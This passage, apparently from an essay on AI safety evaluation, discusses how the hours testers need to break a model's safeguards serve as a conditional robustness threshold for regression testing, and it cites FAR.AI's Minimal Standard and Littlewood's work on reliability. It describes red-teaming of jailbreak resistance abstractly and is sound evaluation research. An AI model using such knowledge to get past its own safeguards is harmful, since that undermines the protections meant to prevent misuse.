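A conditional threshold is probably most useful for regression testing, which checks whether a new version has lost something the old one had. If the old version took 12 hours to break and the new one takes two, testers know that the new version can be broken in two hours, whatever other paths exist. The old version may have had the same weakness, so testers can try the same attack on it to find out whether the new version is actually weaker. A rise from 12 hours to 30 is less informative, because it shows only that the paths the testers tried now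 take longer to break through.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for safeguards relies on the same asymmetry. Timm and colleagues say a model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art protection, but they don't treat a pass as a guarantee of security.

A conditional threshold doesn't prove that no easier attack exists, or that an attacker with other skills would need as long. It also doesn't establish how much effort misuse takes after someone shares a jailbreak. More testing helps least with highly robust systems, which are the ones people most want certified. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems of modest security, because only those would produce enough breaches to study, and pointed out that attempts to evaluate extremely reliable software had been notably unsuccessful. Similarly, FAR.AI could put an actual price on breaking a model only if it had succeeded in breaking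 it.
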